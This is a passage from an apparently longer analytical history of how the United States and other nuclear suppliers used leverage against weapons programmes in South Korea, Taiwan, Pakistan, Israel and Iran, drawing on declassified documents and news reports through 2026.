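In 1970 President Nixon decided to withdraw an army division from South Korea, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. President Park Chung Hee objected strongly, but the troops left in 1971. According to the State Department's official history, *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XIX, Part 1*, this did only limited damage to goodwill between the two countries. That seems to understate the harm, given that Park then decided to seek a nuclear bomb. The historian Se Young Jang, whom Burr cites, calls the withdrawal a major catalyst for that decision.

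Park had other reasons to doubt the American security guarantee. In 1968 North Korean commandos attacked the Blue House, his official residence, and two days later North Korea seized an American spy ship. The United States responded cautiously to both. In 1971 Nixon began his opening to China without consulting South Korea.

Historians disagree about when the weapons programme began. Burr puts the start of Project 890, as Park's government called it, in the early 1970s. A CIA report of June 1978 dates Park's approval of work on a warhead to December 1974. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (Hayes, Moon and Bruce, 2011), which draws on that report, helps to reconcile the dates. It describes one physicist and one explosives technician working on a weapon design from 1972 at the Agency for Defense Development, the military's research arm, two years before Park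 approved a full project.

South Korea also began trying to buy nuclear technology abroad in 1972. *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020) describes a plan to buy reactors from Canada first and then reprocessing technology from France. The Canadian reactors, the CANDU power reactor and the NRX research reactor, ran on natural uranium, so they did not need American enriched fuel. The NRX was also well suited to making weapons-grade plutonium.

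South Korea had promised not to reprocess American fuel without American consent. In January 1972 it approached American and Japanese companies about reprocessing anyway, but dropped the idea when Washington objected. That May, its science minister opened talks with France's atomic energy commission, which signed a memorandum of understanding in October 1974, according to Choi and Lee. With a Canadian reactor and a French reprocessing plant, South Korea could have made plutonium without needing American permission.

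### How Washington found out

India's test in May 1974 used plutonium from a reactor of the NRX type. Canada then ended talks about selling one to South Korea, at the United States' request. In July the departing American ambassador, Philip Habib, reported a "visceral feeling" in his embassy that senior South Korean defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. He had little evidence beyond conversations and a newspaper editorial.

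Better evidence arrived in November. A report prepared for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. A French diplomat then confirmed to an American official that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. In December the embassy found a "strong presumption" that Seoul had decided on the first phases of a weapons programme. According to Burr, Richard Lawless, a junior CIA officer in Seoul, discovered that the secret project had an office in the Blue House. In January 1975 American intelligence agencies concluded that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them within ten years.

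American officials found out about South Korea's programme partly because it had to buy a plant abroad, and the seller's government was already talking to them about export rules. International inspectors played no part in the discovery, because South Korea did not yet have a plant for them to inspect.

### Bringing Canada and France on side

The new ambassador, Richard Sneider, wanted to confront Seoul directly and early, but the State Department decided to secure its legal rights first. It asked Seoul to confirm that the two countries' nuclear agreement gave the United States a veto over reprocessing fuel used in American-supplied reactors, and by late summer Seoul had agreed. Canada negotiated a similar veto for fuel used in Canadian-supplied reactors. South Korea could then buy the French plant, but it would need American or Canadian permission to reprocess any fuel there unless it found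 another reactor supplier. By November, French companies were discussing the sale of two reactors.

Canada had also made South Korea join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) reports that South Korean officials still hoped to get the NRX when they ratified the treaty, although Canadian officials thought a sale unlikely. Seoul may therefore have seen joining as a step towards the reactor it wanted for its bomb, and it continued its talks with France.

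The French government was split over the sale. Its atomic energy commission and the prime minister, Jacques Chirac, wanted it to go ahead. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted better relations with Washington, including American help with ballistic missiles and a powerful computer. He could not easily cancel a French contract on American orders, so he delayed approval and asked President Ford to get Seoul to cancel. Another French official told the Americans that reprocessing sales brought in little money, and that France would accept cancellation if the company, Saint-Gobain, recovered its costs.

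Choi and Lee argue that American nuclear assistance helped change France's position. The timing fits, since France repeated its requests for help in October and November 1975, while it was holding up the Korean project. But Ford's offer of extra missile help was still waiting for Congress that autumn, and Choi and Lee's evidence does not show an explicit trade. India's nuclear test had also made France more nervous about nuclear sales of this kind.

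Washington tried not to make France a commercial rival over South Korea. In December it told Sneider that it did not want to stop French companies from selling reactors or ordinary fuel technology. France could give up a small, dangerous contract and still compete for larger ones, unlike the sellers in the earlier two-seller example.

### Seoul refuses twice

Kissinger hesitated to press South Korea. State Department officials suspected he feared putting too much pressure on an already nervous ally, especially after South Vietnam fell in April 1975. In June Park told the Washington Post that South Korea would have to develop a bomb if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. Kissinger's White House staff pointed out that stopping the French plant would not remove Park's reasons for wanting one. Kissinger nevertheless approved an approach to South Korea in late summer.

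Sneider put the request to South Korea's science minister, who called the plant a "learning tool". Korean nuclear officials offered to let American technicians into it whenever they liked. They also asked why Japan, which had not even ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could have a much larger French plant. The Americans answered that Japan had made its plans years earlier, had a much bigger nuclear industry and did not face North Korea across a fortified border.

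By then Sneider no longer wanted a fight. He told the State Department on 4 September that the deputy prime minister had warned him of a very serious confrontation with Park if he persisted. Officials in Seoul were so afraid of Park's reaction that they had not told him about the American request. Sneider thought the Koreans were a long way from a bomb and that Washington would have other chances to stop them.

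Four days later the acting foreign minister refused to cancel, and Sneider told him that this put an American loan for the Kori-2 power reactor at risk. In October the South Korean ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to matter for weapons. American officials replied that it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium a year if it ran continuously, which is two and a half times the IAEA's "significant quantity". The ambassador admitted that the point was "devastating", but on 23 October his government again refused to cancel.

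The deputy prime minister had warned that Park would react badly, and he was right at least about Park's position, since Park was directly involved in the October refusal.

### The decision to press harder

In November Habib, now in charge of East Asia at the State Department, and Winston Lord, its head of policy planning, set out the choices for Kissinger in *Korean Reprocessing* (1975): accepting the plant with tight restrictions, asking Park to postpone it, increasing the pressure on Seoul, or asking France to cancel. They thought Seoul was partly bluffing, and that it expected Washington to give way or other suppliers to step in.

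Sneider wanted a delay of two or three years, during which the United States would let Park know it understood his interest in a future weapon. Park might have found this proposal the easiest to accept. Habib and Lord rejected it because it would appear to approve of a Korean bomb and could let Seoul blackmail Washington over any withdrawal of American troops. As a fallback, they would accept a five-year delay with no such message.

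They recommended narrower pressure than later accounts of the case might suggest. Washington would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, refuse permission to reprocess American fuel, and warn that other nuclear cooperation would suffer. It would not break existing fuel contracts or threaten the alliance. But the draft message to Seoul said that a Korean ability to make plutonium could seriously affect "political and security relationships", and South Korean officials would almost certainly have understood that this included the alliance.

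Congress made the threat to the loan credible. According to a memo held by the National Security Archive, the chairman of the responsible House subcommittee had told the Export-Import Bank, which would provide the credits, that financing the reactor would be inadvisable unless Seoul gave up the plant. Seoul therefore could not count on saving the loan by persuading the president. The opposition in Congress also made the reward more credible, because cancelling the plant would remove the main objection there.

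The State Department's science bureau thought Park might want only the option of a bomb, and questioned how hard the United States could press a treaty member over a small plant under safeguards. The department's intelligence bureau replied that South Korea would need the plant whether it wanted a bomb or only the option of one. Kissinger approved the tougher approach on 2 December while travelling in China.

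### January 1976

At a meeting in Japan from 10 to 12 December, a representative of the company that was to build the plant told a South Korean nuclear official that Giscard was withholding approval because he doubted that the project was peaceful. Seoul sent more assurances, but the delay continued.

South Korean officials then began asking what the United States would offer in return for cancellation. Washington suspected they were stalling. In a telegram of 19 December, *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), the State Department told Sneider to take the matter to Park himself and not to discuss details of future help until South Korea had agreed to cancel. But it allowed him to mention a possible reactor fuel factory, which could also help Park save face.

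This left each government waiting for the other. According to Sneider's report to the State Department, the deputy prime minister told him on 14 January that Seoul had come a "long way" towards reversing its decision but still needed assurances about American help. The minister was more worried about Canada, whose deadline for signing the CANDU deal was 26 January. He said the Blue House would blame the United States if Canada refused to sign. Sneider replied that Canada made its own decisions and that cancelling the French contract would solve both problems.

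An American team was due in Seoul on 22 January, and South Korea cancelled the contract before the end of the month. Kissinger agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that the allies had struck a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

It is hard to say which country's pressure was decisive. Choi and Lee emphasise France, because Seoul gave up once it realised that the plant would not arrive. On that reading, the suppliers stopped the programme more by denying South Korea the technology than by persuading it to give up. But Park could have kept the contract and waited for a friendlier French government. By January, waiting would have meant losing an American loan and a Canadian reactor for a plant he might never get. In the earlier model, France lowered *q*, the chance that the programme would succeed,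 while Canada and the United States raised *L*, what he stood to lose.

South Korea's reward was modest. American and South Korean officials discussed further nuclear help in February and June 1976, but Choi and Lee found no later talks on revising the two countries' nuclear agreement.

### The bomb project outlives the French plant

Project 890 continued after South Korea lost the plant. The warhead group had about fifty scientists and technicians, and by mid-1976 more than 250 people were working on missiles. South Korea had also been negotiating with Belgium for a plant to make fuel containing plutonium, which the CIA thought could have given it enough plutonium for about one bomb a year. The United States and Canada used their financing of South Korea's power reactors to make it drop that plan as well.

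The United States then escalated its threats. According to Hayes and colleagues, the US military told Seoul early in 1976 that it could lose support for its nuclear power programme, and American officials directly warned their South Korean cabinet counterparts that the weapons programme endangered the alliance. Park suspended all of Project 890 that December.

The CIA also pointed to weaknesses in the programme itself. Infighting and technical incompetence had kept the warhead group from making much progress, South Korea had no immediate need for a bomb, and nobody had written a study of the case for and against having one. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) adds that Park had approved the work alone after a vague briefing. These weaknesses made the programme fairly easy to give up.

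Hayes and colleagues give most weight to signs that the United States would defend South Korea. In August 1975 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger met Park, and that year American generals revised their war plan to include a rapid advance into the North. After North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at the border in August 1976, the United States sent warships and flew daily practice bombing runs with B-52s. Henry Kissinger said he had never seen the North Koreans so scared.

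Reassurance can't fully explain the decision, though. In November 1976 Americans elected Jimmy Carter, who wanted to withdraw troops from South Korea. Hayes and colleagues themselves say his victory confirmed Park's worst fears, yet Park suspended the programme a month later, which would have been a strange time to stop if reassurance had been the main reason. A mixture of threats, poor results and earlier reassurance fits the timing better.

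### What continued after 1976

In January 1977 Carter ordered plans to withdraw American nuclear weapons, and in May South Korean officials began to talk publicly about a nuclear option. In September South Korea resumed work on its missile, a heavily altered version of the American Nike Hercules air-defence missile, and tested it successfully a year later.

In June 1978 the CIA reported no evidence of nuclear weapon design, enrichment, reprocessing, weapon fabrication or a stockpile of fissile material. At American insistence, the institute set up to take over reprocessing had been limited to examining used fuel rods. Some South Korean researchers still thought they should keep the option of a bomb open by working on missiles and high explosives. South Korea had therefore kept part of the means to deliver a bomb and some of the skills to make one, but it had no source of fissile material.

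The head of Park's intelligence service shot him dead in October 1979. Many South Koreans suspected that the CIA had arranged the murder to end his nuclear ambitions, but Hayes and colleagues note that the agency's fairly calm assessment the year before is hard to reconcile with that rumour. General Chun Doo-hwan seized control of the army in December and later became president.

Chun closed most of what remained. In the early 1980s his government merged the country's two nuclear research institutes, dropped the word "atomic" from the merged institute's name, and dismissed hundreds of staff from the defence agency that had worked on missiles. Chun had taken power by force and badly wanted American recognition. Carter had already shelved the troop withdrawal, and in February 1981 President Reagan received Chun at the White House and promised that the troops would stay. Historians often see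 the closures as a concession made in return for that acceptance. This is a reasonable guess, but Chun also had his own reasons to break up organisations loyal to Park.

Even then, some scientists did not stop completely. In 1982, under the government that had supposedly ended the programme, they separated less than a gram of plutonium in an experiment that South Korea did not report to the IAEA until 2004. This work fell far short of a weapons programme.

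### Taiwan gets its reactor first

Taiwan's nuclear planning began after China tested a bomb in October 1964. In 1967 a military institute proposed a heavy-water reactor and a plant to separate plutonium. A physicist who advised President Chiang Kai-shek argued against the plan, but a version of it went ahead under a civilian label at the new Institute of Nuclear Energy Research. In 1969 Canada sold the institute a 40-megawatt research reactor similar to India's.

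Taiwan's reactor started up in 1973 and could make enough plutonium each year for at least one bomb. By then Canada had little influence over how Taiwan used it, because Canada had recognised the government in Beijing in 1970 and broken off relations with Taiwan. Taiwan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It lost its place in the IAEA in 1971, but inspectors continued to visit under an arrangement involving the United States.

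Taiwan still needed a way to extract the plutonium. It negotiated with a West German company for a reprocessing plant, but in 1973 Washington persuaded both sides to drop the deal. France also stopped a reprocessing sale to Taiwan. According to Habib and Lord, it did so for its own diplomatic and strategic reasons, without an American request. Taiwan's scientists then built a small reprocessing laboratory themselves. In 1974 the CIA judged that Taiwan had a weapon in mind and could make one in about five years.

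### Taiwan's promises, 1976 to 1978

In the summer of 1976 IAEA inspections raised questions about the research reactor's fuel, and American newspapers reported that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing. The American ambassador, Leonard Unger, protested. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the premier and Chiang Kai-shek's son, promised that Taiwan would neither develop nuclear weapons nor do anything connected with reprocessing. His government repeated the pledge in a diplomatic note.

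American experts visited the institute in early 1977 and found that the laboratory and the reactor were still there, and that much of the research made more sense for a weapon than for electricity. The new Carter administration therefore demanded that Taiwan close the reprocessing laboratory, give up its separated plutonium, end other sensitive fuel work and shut down the reactor while inspectors checked the fuel. Taiwan agreed. If it had refused, it could have lost American nuclear cooperation just as its first large nuclear power station, which needed American enriched fuel, was nearing completion.

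In 1978 American officials suspected that Taiwan was secretly researching enrichment, which would have given it another route to a bomb. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to Chiang, now president. Chiang gave further assurances and complained that few other governments would put up with such treatment.

In January 1979 the United States recognised Beijing in place of Taipei, and its defence treaty with Taiwan ended a year later. But it still sold Taiwan arms and reactor fuel.

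### The informant and the 1988 shutdown

The research reactor was running again by then, and in the 1980s the institute returned to weapons-related work. It began building new hot cells, which are shielded rooms where technicians handle intensely radioactive material by remote control. Hot cells have ordinary research uses but can also be used to separate plutonium.

This time the United States had a source inside the institute, its deputy director Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, who had been passing information to the CIA for several years. In January 1988 the agency took him and his family to the United States. Chiang Ching-kuo died a few days later, and American officials confronted his successor, Lee Teng-hui, with what they knew.

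Lee's government gave way within weeks. It shut down the reactor for good, dismantled the unfinished hot cells and gave up the heavy water the reactor needed to run. The United States had begun shipping the used fuel to South Carolina a few years earlier and took the rest over the following years.

Some Taiwanese still regard Chang as a traitor. He has said he wanted to keep a weapon out of the hands of reckless officers. Officials from the period have maintained that Taiwan wanted only the ability to build a bomb quickly. That may be true, but the reactor, hot cells and used fuel would have served Taiwan whether it meant to build a bomb or only to be able to. The State Department's intelligence bureau had made a similar argument about the French plant for South Korea.

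### Why one country took longer to stop

South Korea lost its route to plutonium in 1976, while Taiwan kept one until 1988. Both countries depended on American fuel and arms, so dependence alone does not explain the difference.

| | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the United States | Troops, a defence treaty, arms, reactor loans and fuel | Arms and reactor fuel, and a defence treaty until 1980 |
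| How outsiders detected the programme | Embassy and CIA reporting, and a French diplomat | Inspectors, American expert visits and a CIA informant |
| Canadian research reactor | Refused | Sold in 1969 |
| Foreign reprocessing plant | French contract cancelled | West German and French deals stopped |
| American promises | Reactor credits, technical help and continued protection | Continued nuclear supply, but no lasting defence treaty |

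The most important difference is probably that Taiwan already had a research reactor. It had bought the reactor before India's nuclear test, whereas South Korea tried to buy one after Canada had learned from that test. Suppliers could stop South Korea by refusing deliveries. Taiwan had a source of plutonium and could build a small laboratory to extract it, so Washington had to find out what was happening inside an existing institute and then get equipment removed.

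American officials knew from intelligence what to ask for, but they had difficulty using it because they did not want to reveal their sources to Seoul. In November 1975 they were still debating how much to tell France. A supplier that cannot show its evidence will find it harder to persuade other suppliers, or to rebut a target's claim that its plant is for research. Once Chang was safely abroad, the United States no longer had to protect its best source in Taiwan and could be blunt.

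Neither country's promises were reliable on their own. Park gave Schlesinger his personal word in August 1975, four months after signing the French contract, while his scientists were working on a warhead. Taiwan's pledge of 1976 was followed by suspected enrichment work in 1978 and the hot cells in the 1980s. Each time, inspectors or spies discovered that the promise was not being kept. Inspection can also make a promise more likely to last, because it raises the chance of being caught and punished, which is *p* in the earlier model. It has to continue because a government can change its mind after inspectors leave.

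Removing the equipment and material mattered more than obtaining written pledges. A government can break a pledge quickly, but South Korea would have needed years to replace the French plant, and after 1988 Taiwan had neither a suitable reactor nor the fuel it had used. The partial measures of 1977 had closed Taiwan's laboratory but left the reactor in place, and the institute later began building new cells to go with it.

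Physical changes are harder for the target to accept because they are hard to reverse. Seoul gave up a plant it could not easily get back, in exchange for American help that Washington could later reduce. It was therefore sensible for Seoul to ask for assurances before cancelling, even if this was also a way of stalling. Washington had an equally good reason to refuse, since it might have given the assurances and got only a postponement. Canada's deadline helped to break the deadlock because Seoul now stood to lose by waiting.

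### Could something other than pressure explain the outcomes?

One rival explanation is that Park never intended to build a bomb and used the programme to get more protection and money out of Washington. Choi and Lee describe research along these lines, and both Park's threat in the Washington Post and Seoul's haggling over compensation fit it. However, a government that wants to trade a programme away needs the other side to know about it, and Park hid Project 890 for years. The project also continued for eleven months after he cancelled the French contract. He may well have begun bargaining once he was caught, but that does not mean he wanted only a bargain from the start.

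Improved security explains South Korea's case better than Taiwan's. American shows of force in 1976 probably made it easier for Park to stop, as Reagan's promise probably did for Chun. Taiwan lost its defence treaty, resumed secret work, and then closed its reactor in 1988 without regaining the treaty. Relations with China had begun to improve by then, but China still claimed the island. American pressure, backed by Taiwan's need for arms and fuel, explains the sudden shutdown much better than improved security does.

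Domestic politics is a more plausible explanation. Both countries finally closed their programmes under new leaders who had not started them and who needed American support. The political scientist Etel Solingen, whose work Choi and Lee summarise, argues that South Korea, Taiwan and Japan held back because a bomb would have put their export-led growth at risk, which relied on a world market led by the United States.

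This explanation conflicts with leverage less than it first appears, because a country that depends on exports has more to lose by displeasing the United States. It also doesn't explain the timing. South Korea and Taiwan were already trading heavily when they began their programmes, and Park and Chiang Ching-kuo both backed down while still in power, soon after the United States made specific demands. The arrival of new leaders may explain why the later closures went further.

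The loans and fuel were also easier to threaten than the alliance. In South Korea, Washington threatened the Kori-2 credits first and brought up the alliance only later, which is broadly what Lanoszka would recommend. But this order can't show that the threats to loans and fuel would have worked alone. In January 1976, Park knew that his country's defence depended on the government making those threats, and he had already seen one American division leave.

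## Why leverage failed in Pakistan, Israel and Iran

American officials failed to stop Pakistan's programme in the same period that they were stopping those in Seoul and Taipei, and they had already given up trying in Israel. Iran is a mixed case because it accepted strict limits in a 2015 deal, under pressure from many countries at once, but abandoned them after the United States pulled out.

### Pakistan's second route to a bomb

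Pakistan lost a war with India in 1971, and soon afterwards President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons. In 1973 his government began negotiating with a French firm for a reprocessing plant. American intelligence agencies thought Pakistan could not build a bomb without extensive foreign help, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. The French plant seemed to provide that help, so the United States concentrated on stopping the sale.

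The Carter administration quietly cut off development aid in September 1977. France also had doubts by then, and proposed altering the plant to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium unsuitable for a weapon. General Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto that July, refused, and French officials concluded that he wanted a bomb. Pakistan announced the end of the deal in August 1978. By October the United States was ready to resume aid, starting with $77 million for development and food.

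The CIA had judged in April 1978 that if France backed out, the odds of Pakistan developing any nuclear explosive would "sharply diminish". But Pakistan was already working on an enrichment plant. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had stolen the gas centrifuge designs for it from Urenco, a European enrichment company, in the Netherlands. Gas centrifuges are fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. The United States had worked with the Dutch, British and West German governments since 1960 to keep this technology secret (Burr 2019, *Maintain Impediments*).

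Khan's agents then set out to buy centrifuge parts, which were harder to block than a reprocessing plant. A plant comes from one seller under one contract, which the seller's government can block, while centrifuge parts come from many companies and most of the parts also have ordinary industrial uses. One such part is the high-frequency inverter, which powers the centrifuge motors. British officials learned that Khan's network was trying to buy inverters but acted too late, and Pakistan soon learned to make its own.

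In 1974, American analysts thought it "highly unlikely" that a secret centrifuge programme could escape their notice. They discovered Pakistan's only in 1978, after British customs officials spotted a pattern of suspicious purchases. By January 1979 they believed that Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical technology, and that export controls could only "marginally complicate" its work. This was slightly too pessimistic, because Khan still lacked the designs that stopped the centrifuges from shaking themselves apart, but his engineers could solve that problem without buying anything.

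The United States and Britain ran a secret diplomatic campaign against these purchases of "gray area" technology (National Security Archive, 2011). Other governments were less willing to act. When the American envoy Gerard Smith toured Western Europe in November 1979, French officials told him they had done enough by cancelling the reprocessing plant, and the West Germans would not commit themselves. China later gave Pakistan more direct help. By Khan's account, it supplied a bomb design and 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about two bombs by the IAEA's measure.

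### Aid to Pakistan, cut and restored

On 6 April 1979 the United States announced that it had suspended aid to Pakistan, as the Symington amendment required. The News International's *A chronology of US aid suspension to Pakistan* puts American economic and development aid that year at only around $60 million. The American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, had already concluded that no outside pressure would work and that only a security guarantee against India might. Washington did not want to give one. Two State Department officials instead proposed a $290 million package of military and economic aid, but their colleagues rejected it, partly because Congress would never pay a country that was visibly building a bomb.

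Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American help to the Afghan resistance. President Carter offered Zia $400 million, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". (The News International's *All our rulers have carried a begging bowl to US* puts the offer at $325 million over three years.) In April 1980 the CIA reported that officials in Islamabad believed Washington had become "reconciled" to a Pakistani nuclear capability.

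In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to give Pakistan $3.2 billion in military and economic aid, and Congress waived the sanctions that stood in the way. By the middle of the decade Pakistan was receiving more than $600 million a year, as well as F-16 fighters. American officials knew that Pakistan's nuclear programme was meant to produce weapons. In July 1982 President Reagan sent General Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Zia that the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's purchasing for the programme, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. The aid continued for seven years after an American memo of June 1983 found "unambiguous evidence" of a weapons programme (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

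In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush signed the certifications during the war in Afghanistan. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes officials arguing over whether to enforce their own "red lines". In October 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left, Bush stopped certifying and the aid ended. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that his administration had asked for $564 million for the following year.

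In the earlier model, a threat works only if *L* (what the target would lose) and *p* (the chance that the supplier would punish it) are both high. In 1979 *p* was high, but Pakistan had only about $60 million to lose. In the mid-1980s it had ten times as much to lose, but it had good reason to think that the United States would not cut it off. When the United States finally withdrew a large sum in 1990, Pakistan had already had enough enriched uranium for a bomb for about seven years.

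An earlier cut might not have stopped Zia either. Pakistani leaders regarded the bomb as a matter of national survival, and nobody had offered them another protection against India. American aid may still have persuaded Pakistan to hold off testing a weapon. In 1980 the White House wanted to waive sanctions as long as Pakistan did not test one, and Pakistan did not do so until 1998, two weeks after India tested. India's restraint until then explains the delay at least as well as American aid does.

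Epstein and Kronstadt (2012) write in *Pakistan*, a Congressional Research Service report, that Congress permanently waived its proliferation sanctions in October 2002, when the United States again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. They add that decades of fluctuating aid convinced many Pakistanis that the United States was an unreliable ally. Khan had meanwhile become a supplier himself, selling nuclear technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran through his network, so the failure in Pakistan also weakened the suppliers' leverage over other countries.

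### Kennedy's demand to inspect Dimona

France agreed in 1957 to build Israel a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, with an underground plant for extracting plutonium. American officials did not work out what the site was until late 1960. The United States supplied nothing that Dimona needed, so it could not threaten to withhold fuel or parts, and it had no defence treaty with Israel. But it provided economic aid and political support, and Israel wanted American weapons.

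President Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor at Dimona might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for nuclear help, as Coe notes in his review of Miller's book in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues. American scientists visited Dimona in 1961, and again in 1962 for less than an hour. In May 1963 Kennedy wrote to Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion that American support for Israel would be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about the reactor. Ben-Gurion resigned in June. In July Kennedy repeated the warning to Ben-Gurion's successor, Levi Eshkol, and asked for a visit every six months.

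In August Eshkol agreed to visits but avoided committing to that schedule. Kennedy was assassinated in November. Under President Johnson, American scientists visited about once a year, usually for a day, and saw what their hosts chose to show them. They never found the underground plant. Kennedy's threat had won access, but not enough for the scientists to discover whether Israel was making plutonium for a bomb. The visits may have helped Israel, because each one let American officials report that they had found no proof of a weapons programme.

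### The fighter sale and the understanding of 1969

American leverage over Israel increased suddenly in June 1967. France, until then Israel's main source of combat aircraft, stopped deliveries during Israel's war with its Arab neighbours. Israel turned to the United States for 50 F-4 Phantoms, the best fighter-bombers it could hope to buy. Historians generally believe that Israel had already built one or two crude nuclear devices by then.

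In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, tried to make the sale of aircraft to Israel depend on nuclear restraint. He asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what Israel meant by its standard promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Rabin suggested that a weapon had not been introduced if nobody had tested or announced it. Warnke answered in writing that the United States counted physical possession as introduction. But President Johnson had already decided to sell the aircraft without requiring Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It was an election year, both parties supported the sale, and the Soviet Union was rearming Egypt and Syria.

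The Nixon administration reopened the question in 1969, before the first Phantoms had arrived. Pentagon officials wanted to hold them back until Israel gave firmer promises. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, warned him in July that Israel could make the dispute public, which would bring enormous political pressure on the White House. He suggested that the United States might settle for keeping an Israeli bomb from becoming a publicly established fact.

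The aircraft began to arrive in September. Prime Minister Golda Meir met Nixon alone at the White House on 26 September, and no record of their conversation has come to light. Later documents and behaviour indicate they agreed that Israel would neither test a bomb nor announce that it had one, and that the United States would stop pressing it to sign the treaty. The visits to Dimona also ended.

Nobody can know whether withholding the Phantoms would have worked. Israel's leaders believed that their country's existence was at stake, and if they already had a bomb, Washington would have been asking them to give it up. Refusing the aircraft could also have made a bomb more useful to them. These are reasons to doubt that the threat would have succeeded, but the record shows only that two presidents had strong leverage and chose not to use it because they thought the consequences would be too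 damaging.

In June 1979 Smith told Carter that accepting Pakistan's nuclear programme would be a mistake, because critics could already accuse the United States of having accepted Israel's. Carter wrote that he agreed, but within a year he offered Pakistan aid.

### What was left to withhold from Iran

The United States was Iran's guarantor and main arms supplier until the revolution of 1979. It then cut off most of what it provided, and in 1995 President Clinton banned nearly all remaining trade and investment. When an exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant in 2002, the United States had almost nothing of its own left to withhold.

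The United States could still try to stop other countries from dealing with Iran. The UN Security Council imposed four rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010, and Russia and China voted for them. An American law of December 2011 threatened to shut foreign banks out of the American financial system if they handled payments for Iranian oil, and in July 2012 the European Union stopped buying that oil. Iran's oil exports roughly halved within two years. American trade with Iran had not changed, but *L* had risen sharply because Iran now stood to lose its customers in Europe and Asia.

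In 2013 Iranians elected President Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted, and two years later Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, shipped out most of its enriched uranium and accepted much closer inspection. The United States estimated that the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

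Sanctions only partly explain the agreement. Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 while sanctions were tightening. The United States also dropped its demand that Iran give up enrichment altogether, and Iran would probably have refused to sign otherwise. The pressure led Iran to accept limits on its programme, which it had earlier refused, but not to end it.

### The withdrawal of 2018

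President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored US sanctions. The other signatories wanted to preserve the agreement but could not deliver what they had promised. European companies left Iran because they would rather lose the Iranian market than the American one. The threat against foreign firms had made the pressure on Iran effective, but it also allowed Washington to cancel the benefits that other countries had promised Iran.

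In the model, this is a collapse in *a*, the chance that benefits continue after the target complies. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the limits, and in 2021 it started enriching to 60 per cent. In the earlier example of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, a plant that has reached 60 per cent has about 4 of the original 993 uranium-238 atoms left to remove to reach 90 per cent.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in February 2026 that the withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement had "dealt a profound blow to trust". *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), the Jewish Press editorial that quotes him, replies that Iran's duty to accept inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never depended on that agreement. This is legally correct, but the closer inspection and the low limit on enrichment came from the agreement, and Iran had accepted them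 in exchange for trade that it then lost.

### Iran after the fighting and talks of 2025–26

The June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites came while Washington and Tehran were negotiating. A larger war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were again among the targets, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that Iran would at least have diluted its enriched uranium, while the United States would have waived sanctions without permanently ending them. AFP's *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal* (2026) adds that the plan included a $300 billion reconstruction fund.

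The memorandum soon fell apart over the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. Iran has tried to control shipping there, and the US Navy is blockading Iranian ports. In September negotiators in New York discussed ending both restrictions in stages, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026), but they reached no agreement.

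Reports conflict on whether the United States would let Iran enrich uranium. *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relays a claim by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya that Washington would accept enrichment to 3.67 per cent, the 2015 limit, and release $6–9 billion of frozen Iranian money. According to another Al Arabiya report, cited in the Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, Washington is demanding written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, although Qatar was still passing messages between the two sides.

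Iran now has a lot to lose. IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* reports that Iranian consumer prices rose 88.7 per cent in the year to October. But a blockade is closer to an attack than to a supplier's refusal, and it does nothing to convince Iran that compliance would be rewarded. Araghchi complained that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June agreement, and asked what use another agreement would be if it "is violated two months later and war resumes".

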